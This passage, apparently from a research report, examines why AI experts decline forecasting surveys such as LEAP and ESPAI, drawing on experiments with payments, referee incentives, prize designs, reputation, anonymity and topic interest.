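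In titotal's view, a single number can't show what an expert believes. Two people might both answer 50%, one because she trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, the other because he expects the panel to vote at random. titotal proposed asking directly for the chance of each scenario and adding a question about the panel that the institute could score. This would lengthen the survey, but it would show what the experts believe. LEAP's eighth-wave question about artificial general intelligence partly solves the problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. Panelists still have to predict their colleagues' judgment, but they no longer have to convert a probability into a share of votes.

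Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not undermine the rest of the report. The error affected one of 18 questions, although that question came closest to what many readers wanted to know.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) raises a different complaint about the same question, which is that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. No scenario fits someone who expects less. They can still pick "slow" as the closest match, but the results will then hide how sceptical they are. Reading three ambitious scenarios may also have raised people's expectations. Todd found that recent AI progress has been faster than most forecasters predicted, so the complaint is weaker for software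 than for household robots.

The dispute exposed a real flaw, but there is little sign that it drove experts away. The first three waves ended before the dispute began, so it cannot have caused the drop after the first wave. At least 204 of the original experts completed the eighth wave, about five months after the correction. The scenario question may have put people off when they first saw it, but nobody has tested this.

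Objections to particular questions seem to explain little of the nonresponse to ESPAI, unless many people remembered the questions from an earlier edition. In 2023, about 500 people looked at the questions and left without answering any, which was only about 3% of the roughly 15,700 people who received an invitation and did not respond. Among respondents, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and even the most-skipped question had a 90% answer rate. General distrust of forecasting is harder to rule out, because someone who dislikes the whole idea might never open the survey.

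The third objection concerns the sponsors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, helped fund LEAP, and AI Impacts has links to researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics have suggested that AI Impacts might adjust its survey to please its funders. AI Impacts replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It also raises much of the money specifically to pay respondents, which is meant to reduce nonresponse bias. These points defend the results, but a researcher who distrusts the funders might decline without hearing them.

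AI Impacts' 2022 test of different logos is better evidence on this point. Some invitations carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction from AI. Others carried the logo of Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute or AI Impacts, and some had no logo. Response rates were about the same. But Katja Grace changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and sent it out in small batches, so the test could have missed a modest effect. It could also have missed an effect limited to the most prominent researchers, who may be more likely to have opinions about these organisations.

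### Measured, reported or inferred

No organiser has measured how much each of these explanations contributes to refusals. Researchers probably decline most often because they pay little attention to unsolicited requests, and a shortage of time makes this worse. Confidentiality is the best-supported reason for skipping particular questions, while there is least evidence that doubts about the exercise cause many refusals.

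| Explanation | Measured | Reported by the people involved | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and effort | A drop of 23% in LEAP's expert completions after the first wave, or at most 18% by the published headcounts | XPT participants' accounts of fading effort | That lack of time or attention is the main reason people never join |
| Confidentiality | Low participation by staff at leading AI companies, whatever the cause | Several LEAP panelists skip questions because of inside information | That employers' rules lead staff to refuse the whole exercise |
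| Doubts about the exercise | Few people leave ESPAI after seeing its questions | Two of the 12 opt-out answers | That distrust of forecasting or its sponsors keeps many leading researchers away |

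## How much does pay change who takes part?

Offering AI researchers a modest payment gets more of them to answer a survey, but there is little evidence that it brings in the most senior researchers or staff at frontier labs, whose time is worth the most. The best direct evidence comes from a short experiment run before the main mailing of the 2023 ESPAI.

### The ESPAI experiment

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers put their 20,066 email addresses in random order. They offered the first 1,003 people $50 or an equal donation to charity, and offered the next 1,003 nothing. Both groups received invitations on 11 October and a reminder on 13 October. By 15 October, the organisers had decided from the early results to offer the reward to everyone, including the group first offered nothing.

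Grace and colleagues write that the paid group's response rate was "substantially higher", but they do not report either rate. About 8% of all the addresses failed, so each version of the invitation reached about 920 people. With groups this size, if 8% of the unpaid group had answered by then, chance could easily have produced a gap of up to about 2.5 percentage points. Since they called the difference substantial, it was probably larger than that.

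Because the groups were random, the offer almost certainly caused much of the difference. But the comparison covers only four days and one reminder. In 2022, roughly half of the eventual respondents answered only after further reminders, so some people in the paid group may have just answered sooner, without adding to the final total. Extending the offer to the unpaid group was a sensible way to get as many answers as possible, but it left no way to find out whether this had happened.

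The groups were also too small to show whom the money attracted. Suppose a fifth of each group, about 185 people, worked in industry. If the offer raised their response rate from 6% to 9%, the paid group would have had 17 responses from industry and the unpaid group 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Payment can raise the response rate while making leading researchers a smaller share of the sample, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to recruit them. For example, a survey might invite 8,000 junior and 2,000 senior researchers, with 10% of each group responding without payment. If $50 raised the junior rate to 17% and the senior rate to 11%, the overall rate would rise from 10% to almost 16%, but the senior share of respondents would fall from 20% to 14%. In the full 2023 survey, in which everyone was eligible for the reward, highly cited researchers and industry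 staff still responded less often than average. Without comparable figures for an unpaid survey, we can't tell whether the money narrowed or widened these gaps.

AI Impacts pays respondents mainly to reduce nonresponse bias. Researchers with strong opinions about AI may answer for free, but those without them need another reason, and $50 appeals to people largely regardless of their opinions. This is a good argument for paying, even if the money doesn't attract famous people. However, a flat payment could still create a different bias by favouring people with lower incomes.

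The offer also varied by country. People could choose from options such as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to one of 15 charities, but in some countries only the donation was available. Katja Grace puts the cost at about $100,000 and complains of having to send $50 to 2,000 people through many different banking systems. Paying all 2,650 people who finished would have cost $132,500. Her figures are round, but they suggest that some respondents never collected the money.

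### What an hour of forecasting pays

ESPAI and LEAP both pay well for survey work. LEAP's experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, which Murphy and colleagues divide into $166.67 per survey. Dividing each payment by the median time gives these hourly rates:

| Group | Payment per survey | Median time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 respondents | $50 | 16 minutes | $188 |
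| LEAP experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| LEAP superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| LEAP public participants | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The LEAP rates are upper limits because the recorded times exclude research done away from the survey page. An expert who spends another 16 minutes reading elsewhere earns $167 an hour. But someone deciding whether to join knows only the advertised time of 30 to 40 minutes, which implies a rate of $250 to $333 an hour.

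In LEAP, the best-paid group was the hardest to recruit. Superforecasters earn about a quarter of the experts' hourly rate, yet 90% of those invited took part, compared with about 8% of the experts. The superforecasters already liked forecasting, and this difference in interest seems to have mattered far more than the difference in pay.

Some academics also forecast for much less. The Social Science Prediction Platform hosts surveys in which researchers collect predictions of their studies' results. Its *About the Forecasting Panel* page offers panelists $200 for each six months in which they complete at least 80% of the surveys, roughly 15 to 25 projects, or between $8 and $13 each. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of games in which players can punish one another for not contributing, used the platform to find academic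 forecasters. Its organisers directly invited 71 researchers who had published on such games, and six completed the task. Another 47 academics came from the platform's general pool. They received no direct payment for this task, although the platform may have paid some of them. An existing pool of willing forecasters can supply more participants than direct invitations to leading specialists.

LEAP's payment is still worth having for many academics. For a doctoral student living on $40,000 a year, $2,000 is 5% of income. But the payment is tiny compared with what staff at frontier labs earn. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That is $600 an hour over 2,500 working hours, before any salary, and $2,000 is about 0.13% of a year of that stock-based pay. The average includes employees who do no research and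 is weak evidence about pay at other companies, but senior researchers probably earn more than the average.

Lab employees are not paid by the hour, so an evening spent on a survey doesn't cost them $600. The comparison shows only that LEAP's payment is unlikely to change their finances enough to affect whether they take part. The payment could still matter as a courtesy, or as a sign that the organisers value their time.

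### Payments to journal referees

Journal referees are a useful comparison because they are also busy specialists asked for unpaid expert judgment. *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics. One group had the usual six weeks to submit a report, and a second had four. A third group had four weeks and received $100 if they met the deadline. The journal told a fourth group that it would publicly post how long each referee took.

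The shorter deadline reduced the median review time from about 48 days to 36, and the $100 payment reduced it by roughly another eight days. Public posting had a smaller effect. None of these changes much affected how many people agreed to review or the quality of their reports.

So the money got willing reviewers to review sooner but didn't persuade many others to accept. Payment may have had the same effect in ESPAI's four-day comparison, which can't separate faster responses from additional ones. But a referee report takes hours and comes with professional obligations, while a survey from a stranger takes minutes and is easy to ignore. A payment might therefore persuade someone to open an email even if it wouldn't persuade them to review a paper.

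Tenured professors responded less than other referees to the money and the deadline, and more to public posting. They are the group in this experiment most like the leading researchers whom forecasting organisers want. This suggests that reputation may work better than cash for senior academics, but the result is about how quickly they finished a task, not whether they accepted one.

A more recent trial at the journal Critical Care Medicine offered more money and measured acceptance directly. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton et al., 2025) compared invitations that offered $250 for a review with invitations that offered nothing. Of the 715 invitations, 414 included the offer.

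| Outcome | $250 offered | Nothing offered |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 52.7% | 47.8% |
| Completed a review | 49.8% | 42.2% |

The difference in acceptance between paid and unpaid reviewers was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in completed reviews was a little clearer, at 7.6 percentage points. Paid reviewers also finished about a day sooner, and review quality was similar in both groups.

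Each additional review costs the journal much more than $250, because the journal also pays people who would have reviewed for free. For every 100 invitations with the offer, it would pay about $12,450 for roughly 50 reviews, of which only seven or eight were additional, or about $1,600 per additional review. An organiser of a forecasting panel faces the same problem, since most of the money spent on higher pay goes to people who would have joined anyway.

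These reviewers also had a much higher initial acceptance rate than LEAP's experts. Almost half accepted without pay, perhaps because they knew the journal or felt an obligation to it. Payment could have a larger effect where few people accept without it, or a smaller one if those who decline have stopped reading such requests. The trial therefore supports the claim that money can help busy specialists complete a task, but it can't be used to predict how many machine-learning researchers would join for $250.

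### Can a small payment backfire?

A well-known argument against small payments is that someone who helps out of goodwill may start to think of the task as a job once money is involved, and then notice that the job pays badly. When an external reward weakens intrinsic motivation like this, psychologists and economists call it crowding out.

*Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment in which 160 students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. All received a fixed sum for taking part, and some also received money for each correct answer. Students who got no extra money answered an average of about 28 questions correctly. Those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, only a few US cents, averaged about 23. Those paid ten or thirty times that amount averaged about 34 or 35.

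In a second experiment, pairs of school pupils collected donations for charity. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average, while pairs who were paid 1% of what they collected averaged about 154. Pairs who were paid 10% averaged about 219, still less than the unpaid pairs. The organisers paid the pupils from separate funds, not from the donations.

The experiments with researchers and referees show no such harm. In ESPAI, the $50 offer raised the response rate, and at Critical Care Medicine, the $250 offer did not make referees less likely to agree to review. Chetty and colleagues found that after the payments stopped, referees who had received cash were no slower than those who had only been given the four-week deadline, so a temporary payment did not seem to damage their willingness to work promptly for free.

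But Gneezy and Rustichini found harm mainly from very small payments, and $50 for about a quarter of an hour isn't very small for most academics, though it might be for people at frontier labs. They are the most likely to see $50 as an insult, and the ESPAI experiment had too few responses from them to detect an effect. The charity option may reduce this risk, because a well-paid engineer can direct $50 to a cause without seeing it as the price of her time. Nobody has compared offering cash alone with offering a donation option in this population.

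On balance, offering $50 or more is unlikely to put off ordinary researchers. That risk is more plausible when a famous professor is offered a token reward, such as a $5 gift card.

### Prizes for accuracy

A participation payment gives people a reason to take part, but someone who guesses in five minutes earns as much as someone who studies the question for an hour. Accuracy prizes are meant to make participants work harder and report what they believe. Murphy and colleagues cite Karger and colleagues (2021), who found that people forecast more accurately when their rewards depend on a proper scoring rule. LEAP also awards prizes for the best written explanations. People and language models judge the explanations together, using criteria the institute keeps secret so that panelists cannot write to please the judges.

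Accuracy prizes have weaknesses as a way to recruit busy experts. The money is uncertain, and for a forecast about 2030 it may arrive years later. A machine-learning researcher who has never made scored forecasts has little idea how likely she is to win, while an experienced forecaster may expect to do well. Prizes could therefore attract more superforecasters than leading researchers, although no experiment seems to have tested this.

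The way organisers distribute prizes also affects how honestly people forecast, because someone competing for a single prize wants to finish first, whatever her expected score. If eleven participants in a contest with one yes-or-no question all believe the event has a 70% chance, and all say so, they tie and each has a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of the prize. If one of them says 71% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 70%, while her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0001.

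The others can do the same calculation and go higher still, until everyone says 100%. They then tie again, and each person's chance of winning falls back to 9%. Someone who drops to 99% loses if the event happens but wins alone if it does not, which gives her a 30% chance. Participants now do better by differing from the group than by reporting what they believe. An organiser who averages these forecasts learns less about the event than if everyone had honestly said 70%.

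*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for a numerical forecast. In its example, the forecasts cluster together, but the outcome usually falls far above or below all of them. If *n* equally skilled people report honestly, each wins one time in *n*. A person who instead dishonestly reports a number just above or just below everyone else's wins nearly half the time. In a field of 100, that raises the person's chance of winning from 1% to almost 50%.

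Luck matters less in contests with many questions, but Srinivasan and colleagues show that the usual design can still reward the wrong person. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. An expert who sensibly said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88, while someone who carelessly said 40% gets 0.36 and wins the question, because lower scores are better.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring each participant against a combination of the other participants' forecasts, using the actual outcomes to decide whose forecasts should count most. If that combination is 4%, an expert whose forecast is two percentage points away has a squared error of 0.0004, while a careless forecaster who is about 36 points away has one of about 0.13. On real forecasting data, this method predicted people's performance on other questions better than the standard method did. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that honest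 reporting can be the best strategy in an idealised contest that scores people against the true probability. Their practical method only estimates that probability, which makes its incentives harder to analyse.

Earlier researchers proposed lotteries that preserve honest reporting by giving more accurate forecasters a better chance of winning. The lotteries need many more questions to identify the best forecaster reliably, and their randomness may be hard to defend to a professor who had the best score and lost. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, no significant competition has used them.

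A simpler approach combines guaranteed pay with several smaller prizes. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a project that recruited 547 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The project paid $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts and divided a prize pool into awards of $200, $100 and $50. With more winners, participants have less reason to gamble on first place, but someone just below a prize threshold may still gain from an extreme forecast.

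Other designs concentrate the money much more. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* paid the online workers who predicted its results a bonus of $0.50 for each prediction in the most accurate tenth. The next three tenths earned $0.15, $0.04 and $0.01, and the rest earned nothing. About 71% of the bonus money went to the top tenth of predictions, so participants had some of the same incentive to gamble that a single prize creates.

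Instead of holding a contest, organisers can pay each person according to her own score. For example, they could pay $10 for a perfect forecast and subtract $10 times the Brier score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect $7.90 for saying so and $7.80 for saying 80%. To raise that ten-cent reward for honesty to $1, the organisers would have to offer up to $100 per question. For well-paid researchers, such a scheme would probably do more to avoid rewarding dishonesty than to encourage extra effort.

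### Sums large enough to matter

None of these experiments offered an amount that would be significant to a senior researcher at a frontier lab. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents "much more than $50" and measuring the effect. This would show whether higher pay can bring in people who decline the usual offer. If it did, organisers could compare those people's forecasts with the ones they already have.

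Paying everyone more would be expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the project that became LEAP. Paying 250 experts $2,000 a year each to complete every survey would cost $500,000 a year, almost all of the grant's annual value. LEAP has another funder, but doubling every expert's payment would still be a large expense, and much of the extra money would go to people who already take part.

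Paying more to a small group might be more affordable, depending on the goal. Matching $600 an hour would take $440 for a 44-minute survey, or about $5,300 a year. For the 20 panelists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, that would be roughly $106,000 a year. But $5,300 is less than 0.4% of a $1.5 million income. Offering someone with that income the same 5% that LEAP offers a student on $40,000 would take $75,000 a year, or $1.5 million a year for 20 people, which is more than the entire two-year grant.

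The payment needed to recruit someone does not necessarily rise in proportion to their income, so a few thousand dollars might persuade some lab researchers. Others might decline any plausible amount because they dislike forecasting or cannot discuss what they know. A larger payment could even make joining riskier for an employee with confidential information, because it would be harder for her to argue that she had shared her forecast without personal gain.

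## How do reputation and interest in the subject affect who accepts?

A public forecasting record could hurt a famous researcher's reputation more than help it, and a researcher who finds the questions dull has little reason to answer them. The evidence for the effect of interest is better. Survey researchers have often found that people are more willing to answer questions on topics they care about. Fear of a public mistake can't be the main reason people decline ESPAI and LEAP, because neither project publishes forecasts by name.

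### What a forecaster stands to gain or lose

If a tournament publishes every participant's name and score, a good score adds little to the standing of a well-known professor who already has a secure job, funding and invitations to speak. A poor one could embarrass her, especially if she finishes behind amateurs in her own field. For an unknown doctoral student, a top score might bring job offers, while hardly anyone would notice a poor one.

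The table below gives invented dollar values for what each person would pay to get the good result or avoid the poor one. The expected values assume a 50% chance of each result and ignore pay and time.

| | Gain from a good result | Loss from a poor result | Expected value | Chance of a good result needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous professor | $500 | $3,000 | −$1,250 | 86% |
| Unknown student | $3,000 | $100 | +$1,450 | 3% |

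With these numbers, the professor should decline unless she is very confident of doing well or the organisers pay her more than $1,250 for the risk. The student should accept even if he expects to do badly.

The conclusion depends on the assumed losses, and the loss assumed for the professor may be much too high. Colleagues judge her on decades of work, so one bad forecast should barely change their opinion of her. They know almost nothing about the student, so his score could change their opinion of him a lot in either direction. The argument for a large loss therefore has to be that her mistake would get more attention, since a newspaper might report a famous scientist's mistake but not a student's.

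### How reputation changes forecasts

Economists have mostly studied how reputation affects the forecasts people give, not whether they agree to forecast. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares a theory in which forecasters want to convince their audience that they are well informed with one in which they compete for a prize under fixed rules. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines the two in a single model.

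Wanting a reputation for accuracy can make forecasts less accurate. Suppose public information points to economic growth of 3% next year, an economist's private research points to 6%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 4.5%, halfway between them. Readers who assume she is honest can infer from that forecast that her research pointed to 6%. But she expects growth of only 4.5%, so she expects her research to look 1.5 points too high when the official figure comes out. She would seem better informed if readers thought her research had pointed to 4.5%. To give them that impression, she has to report 3.75%, halfway between 3% and 4.5%.

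Readers who understand this incentive will stop taking her forecasts at face value. If she cares only about her reputation, she can credibly tell them whether her research points above or below the public expectation, but not how far.

Competition for a single prize has the opposite effect, pushing her away from the consensus and towards her own research. In the combined model, her forecast is honest only when these two pressures exactly cancel out.

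To see which pressure was stronger, Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 forecasts of US growth that Business Week collected from 1972 to 2004. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, twice the 0.13 that would have made their forecasts most accurate. On this estimate, competition mattered far more than caution. But forecasters who were overconfident in their own research would have produced the same pattern. The forecasters in the sample had also chosen to forecast in public, and may have been bolder than economists who had not.

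The theory of reputation has some experimental support. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, describes a laboratory study in which people reported on an uncertain outcome to evaluators, who then judged how well informed each person was. As the theory predicts, people were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, although some of their other behaviour did not fit the standard theory. Experts disagree widely about many questions on AI, so there is often no firm consensus for them to adjust their forecasts towards. The pressure to do so may therefore be weaker than it is in forecasting economic growth.

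Marinovic and colleagues review several studies that also cast doubt on the idea that established people have the most to fear. Inexperienced stock analysts tend to stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones, perhaps because they still have to earn a reputation. Lamont (2002) found that older and more established economic forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. If machine-learning researchers behave similarly, the invented figures above are too high for the professor's loss and too low for the student's.

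All of these studies cover people who did forecast, but it is a plausible inference that fear of making a mistake also leads people to refuse. A professional forecaster with that fear still has to publish something, so she can only stay near the consensus. A machine-learning researcher can ignore the invitation, and nobody would think less of her for it because most of her colleagues do the same.

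A machine-learning researcher also has less to gain from a good forecasting record than an economist would. Alan Greenspan, for example, ran a consulting firm that sold economic forecasts before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve. Machine-learning researchers advance mainly through their papers and the systems they build, and few employers are likely to ask about their Brier scores.

### Forecasting without a name

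Organisers can remove much of the risk to experts' reputations by keeping forecasts anonymous. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, promised anonymity to the experts whose political forecasts he scored for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of them commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, so a poor public score could have hurt them professionally. His study had no comparison group of experts who weren't promised anonymity, so it can't show how many would have refused without it.

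Anonymity also removes the reputational reward for accuracy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies participants only by code numbers. Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who wrote in 1993 that this lets people forecast what they really believe without fearing the consequences of an error. He added that it also prevents them from claiming credit for a good record, and that some economists thought people would be less accurate when nobody could hold them accountable.

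In the earlier example, anonymity would reduce all four gains and losses to about zero. It would remove the professor's expected loss of $1,250, but also the student's expected gain of $1,450. If reputation were the main influence on who takes part, an anonymous exercise should have little trouble recruiting famous researchers in particular.

ESPAI does not fit this prediction. Most of the people it reached did not respond, and highly cited researchers responded less often than average. Fuller inboxes and busier schedules could explain that gap, but fear of a poor public score can't, because ESPAI neither scores its respondents nor publishes their answers by name. LEAP does score its panelists but doesn't publish individual forecasts by name, and most of the experts it approaches still don't take part.

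This test is imperfect because a promise of anonymity works only on people who read and believe it. Most of those who ignored ESPAI's email never reached the questions. LEAP's organisers can also see each panelist's scores, so a cautious researcher might worry about a leak or about what the organisers would think of her.

Even people who trust a promise of anonymity may not behave differently. Industry experts told Marinovic and colleagues that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Changing the numbers takes effort, and the survey's editor might notice the difference. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were more spread out than Business Week's named forecasts. If being named made forecasters exaggerate, the named forecasts should be more spread out, although the two surveys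 may have had different participants.

### Economists who answer under their own names

Prominent academics will answer questions regularly even when their answers are public. For example, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school polls leading economists on policy questions and publishes each answer beside the member's name. According to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*, the center now has three panels, made up entirely of senior faculty at elite research universities in the United States and Europe.

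The best figures on participation come from the US panel's first year. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) analysed the panel's answers to 80 questions from September 2011 to October 2012. Members said how far they agreed with a statement and rated their confidence from one to ten, but they could also answer "no opinion" or not answer. The main analysis covers 2,834 answers. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a critical commentary on the paper, puts the panel at 41 members, who could have given 3,280 answers. If the membership stayed the same, they answered about 86% of the time.

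Some of those answers were probably "no opinion", since Gordon and Dahl have confidence ratings for only 2,612. Members would still have given a rated answer about 80% of the time. The questions they left blank did not differ systematically from the rest, which Gordon and Dahl take as a sign that members were busy rather than unsure what to say.

This is close to the participation rate in LEAP's second wave among experts who had already joined. Publishing names therefore doesn't seem to make prominent academics drop out, although responding to a few statements takes much less time than a 44-minute survey. The 86% leaves out anyone who refused to join the panel, so it is not an acceptance rate.

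Several features of the Clark Center's panel may attract experts. Members usually see draft questions in advance and can suggest better wording, which helps with the complaint that organisers write bad questions. They can add comments and sources to their answers. *US Economic Experts Panel*, the Clark Center's description of the polls, mentions these opportunities but no payment. Members also appear alongside Nobel laureates and past presidents of the American Economic Association, according to the organisers' account, which Adam Smith, Esq. reproduces in *Ever wish you could commission a quick poll of economic experts*.

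That account also says that the organisers looked for experts "with a keen interest in public policy". Because the members already cared about the questions, the panel is weaker evidence about typical professors, and its high answer rate is easier to explain.

Gordon and Dahl report that younger economists on the panel were less willing to express an opinion. If fear of embarrassment grew with fame, we would expect the most senior members to be the most cautious instead. But the evidence on age is thin. In their estimates, the oldest members were only about one or two percentage points less likely than the youngest to answer "uncertain" or "no opinion", a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gender gap was larger, with men about eight points less likely than women to give one of these answers. Gordon and Dahl also suggest that disagreeing with the consensus may no longer do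 any professional harm late in a career.

But named answers on this panel are less risky than named forecasts in a tournament. In one poll, members considered whether the Federal Reserve's new 2011 policies would raise economic growth by at least 1% in 2012. None agreed, 54% disagreed and 41% were uncertain. Even after 2012, nobody could score these answers conclusively, because nobody could observe what growth would have been without the policies.

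Members can also decline a question without leaving the panel. The Clark Center's *Caroline Hoxby*, which lists one member's answers, includes a question on whether ending enforcement of a US anti-bribery law would increase corruption worldwide. The median member agreed that it would, but Hoxby answered "no opinion" and wrote that most economists lacked the expertise to answer. A tournament forecaster who skips every question outside her expertise may have few left to answer.

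Some leading economists will also give numerical forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises forecasts that 69 leading economists and 52 experts from AI industry and policy gave between October 2025 and February 2026. These 69 economists were willing to take part, so their participation doesn't show how most economists would respond.

### Predictions on one's own terms

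Many leading figures in AI make predictions under their own names outside tournaments. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists five years later, and critics often bring up the prediction, but Hinton still won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

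These examples suggest that famous researchers don't avoid all public exposure, but they may still avoid the kind that a tournament involves. An essayist chooses the subject, the date and how much to hedge. A prediction such as "as early as 2026" is hard to call wrong, whereas a 70% probability on a precisely defined question gets a score. The essayist also reaches a large audience and keeps all the credit if the prediction comes true. In a tournament, the organisers choose the questions, compare the participants and usually publish only an aggregate.

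Senior academics seem to care how they look to their colleagues, since tenured referees responded more than others when a journal publicly posted their reviewing times. Some may find an anonymous survey unattractive because it offers no recognition. An organiser who assumes that prominent people want anonymity could therefore remove the only reward some of them value.

### Why interest matters more when pay is low

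*Paying Respondents for Survey Participation*, by Singer and Kulka, summarises leverage-salience theory, which Groves, Singer and Corning published in 2000. The theory explains survey participation by adding up a person's reasons for and against taking part. "Leverage" is how much a feature of the survey, such as its topic, sponsor or payment, matters to that person. "Salience" is how prominent the feature is when the person decides.

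For example, suppose a survey's length lowers two researchers' motivation by 2 points each. One finds the topic fascinating, which adds 3 points, so she takes part unpaid. The other has no interest in it and declines. A payment that adds 2.5 points would change his decision but not hers. Interest and payment are therefore partial substitutes, and payment has the most effect on people who would otherwise decline.

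Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, designed an experiment to test whether interest in a topic affects who agrees to take a survey. They offered surveys on five topics to people from five populations, chosen for their known connections to the topics, and varied the payment between two conditions. They expected people to cooperate more often when the topic interested them, and payment to narrow the difference. They also tested whether the effect of interest was large enough to distort a survey's main results.

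Several studies in Singer and Kulka's review suggest that pay can make up for a lack of interest. Groves, Singer and Corning found that payment raised response rates more among people who were less involved in their communities. Highly involved people tended to answer without it. Baumgartner and Rathbun (1997) found that payment had a significant effect on people who cared little about the topic and almost none on those who cared about it.

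A test for the US National Survey of College Graduates had a weaker result. Scientists and engineers were more interested in that survey than other graduates, who were therefore underrepresented. The shortfall was 9.8 percentage points without payment and 7.1 with it. That difference was small enough to be due to chance, and it disappeared after extensive follow-up. Reminders may therefore have some of the same effect as payment.

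People also say that interest matters to them. In *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, Keusch cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason for taking part in a survey. This figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people who find surveys boring were less likely to be among the 2,000. Porst and von Briel (1995) let 140 members of a German panel explain in their own words why they took part, and the answers were more varied. Singer and Kulka report that 38% gave reasons connected with the survey, such as its topic or the interviewer, 31% wanted to be useful or felt a social obligation, and 30% had personal reasons, such as having promised to take part.

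For researchers with crowded inboxes, interest in the subject may matter most when they decide whether to open the invitation. Keusch also cites Tuten (1997), who found that interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly influenced whether people opened the message or deleted it. AI Impacts deliberately keeps its invitation vague, which makes it harder for people with strong views on AI risk to select themselves into ESPAI but also gives busy researchers less reason to open it. LEAP can't hide its subject this way, because participants must commit to years of forecasts about AI.

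Machine-learning researchers' interest in AI does not necessarily make them easy to recruit, because enjoying the design of algorithms is different from wanting to estimate AI's effect on jobs or the risk of human extinction. The people most interested in those questions may be policy specialists, economists or safety researchers. Policy experts were more willing to join LEAP, which fits this explanation, although some of them may also see advising on policy as part of their job.

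### Why volunteers join and stay

Long tournaments depend even more on interest, because few organisers can afford to pay participants for all their time. The Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's tournament, relied on thousands of volunteers and paid them at most a few hundred dollars a year, so money was probably not the main attraction. The volunteers may have enjoyed the questions, wanted to test themselves, or hoped to earn the title of superforecaster. That title was a real reward for forecasters with no public reputation, so interest and reputation are hard to separate even among people who were paid almost nothing.

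The XPT's experts had less to gain from a title. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes how he and his colleagues found them. The organisers wrote to people in academic laboratories, industry and think tanks, and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked whether they were experts. Karger calls the result "a convenience sample" of people who were interested in a four-month project. He also says the experts had more ties to effective altruism, and may have been younger, than people would normally expect of a group of experts.

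About 51% of the experts who volunteered dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger attributes this to the experts not having time for every part of the process. The superforecasters may have been busy too, but they already knew they liked forecasting. Someone might apply because they are interested in nuclear weapons or AI and still not enjoy months of forecasting.

A tournament that relies on interest in the subject to recruit participants will tend to attract people who already care about the outcome. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 have strong feelings about AI's long-term effects. Without payment, 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 take part, giving 60 and 40 people. The group with strong feelings is 20% of those invited but 60% of participants. If payment raises the two rates to 32% and 12%, the numbers become 64 and 96, and the group's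 share of participants falls to 40%, which is still twice its share of those invited.

Other ways of raising the response rate can make the sample less balanced. Singer and Kulka describe an exit-poll experiment in which interviewers gave out pens and carried clipboards with the logos of major news organisations. More voters agreed to answer, but the extra respondents were disproportionately Democrats, which made the results less accurate. Similarly, an organisation known for its work on AI risk could recruit more researchers by advertising its name but get a less balanced group, although AI Impacts' rough test of logos found no sign of this.

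A high share of LEAP participants have ties to effective altruism, as one would expect if interest in AI's long-term effects influenced who joined. But members of the movement may also have joined because they trust the organisers more, know other participants or enjoy forecasting, which is popular among them.

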